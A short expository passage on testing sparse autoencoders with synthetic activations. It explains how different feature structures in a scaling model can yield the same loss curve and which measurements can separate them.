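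Synthetic data that behaves like real activations is useful for finding faults in a method. If an SAE mixes correlated features on synthetic data, where the true features are known, it is reasonable to look for the same fault on real activations. It is harder to infer that a shared behaviour has the same cause in both, because different structures can produce the same measurement.

In Michaud and colleagues' model of SAE scaling, the loss falls as N^−0.1 both when every feature needs one dictionary entry and α = 0.1, and when the features are manifolds with β = 0.1 and α = 0.5. An SAE with a dictionary ten times larger finds ten times as many features in the first case but about five times as many in the second. Someone who fitted the model to the loss alone could not tell which case applied.

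Distinguishing such explanations requires a measurement for which they predict different results. Here, tiled manifolds should produce many nearly parallel dictionary entries, while separate features need not. It also helps to set the generator's parameters using one behaviour and test it on another, as Giglemiani and colleagues did when they used the structured code as a starting point. If they had stopped after the first experiment, the difference of only 0.11 from real targets could have been mistaken for evidence that the code captured how GPT-2's activations are built.
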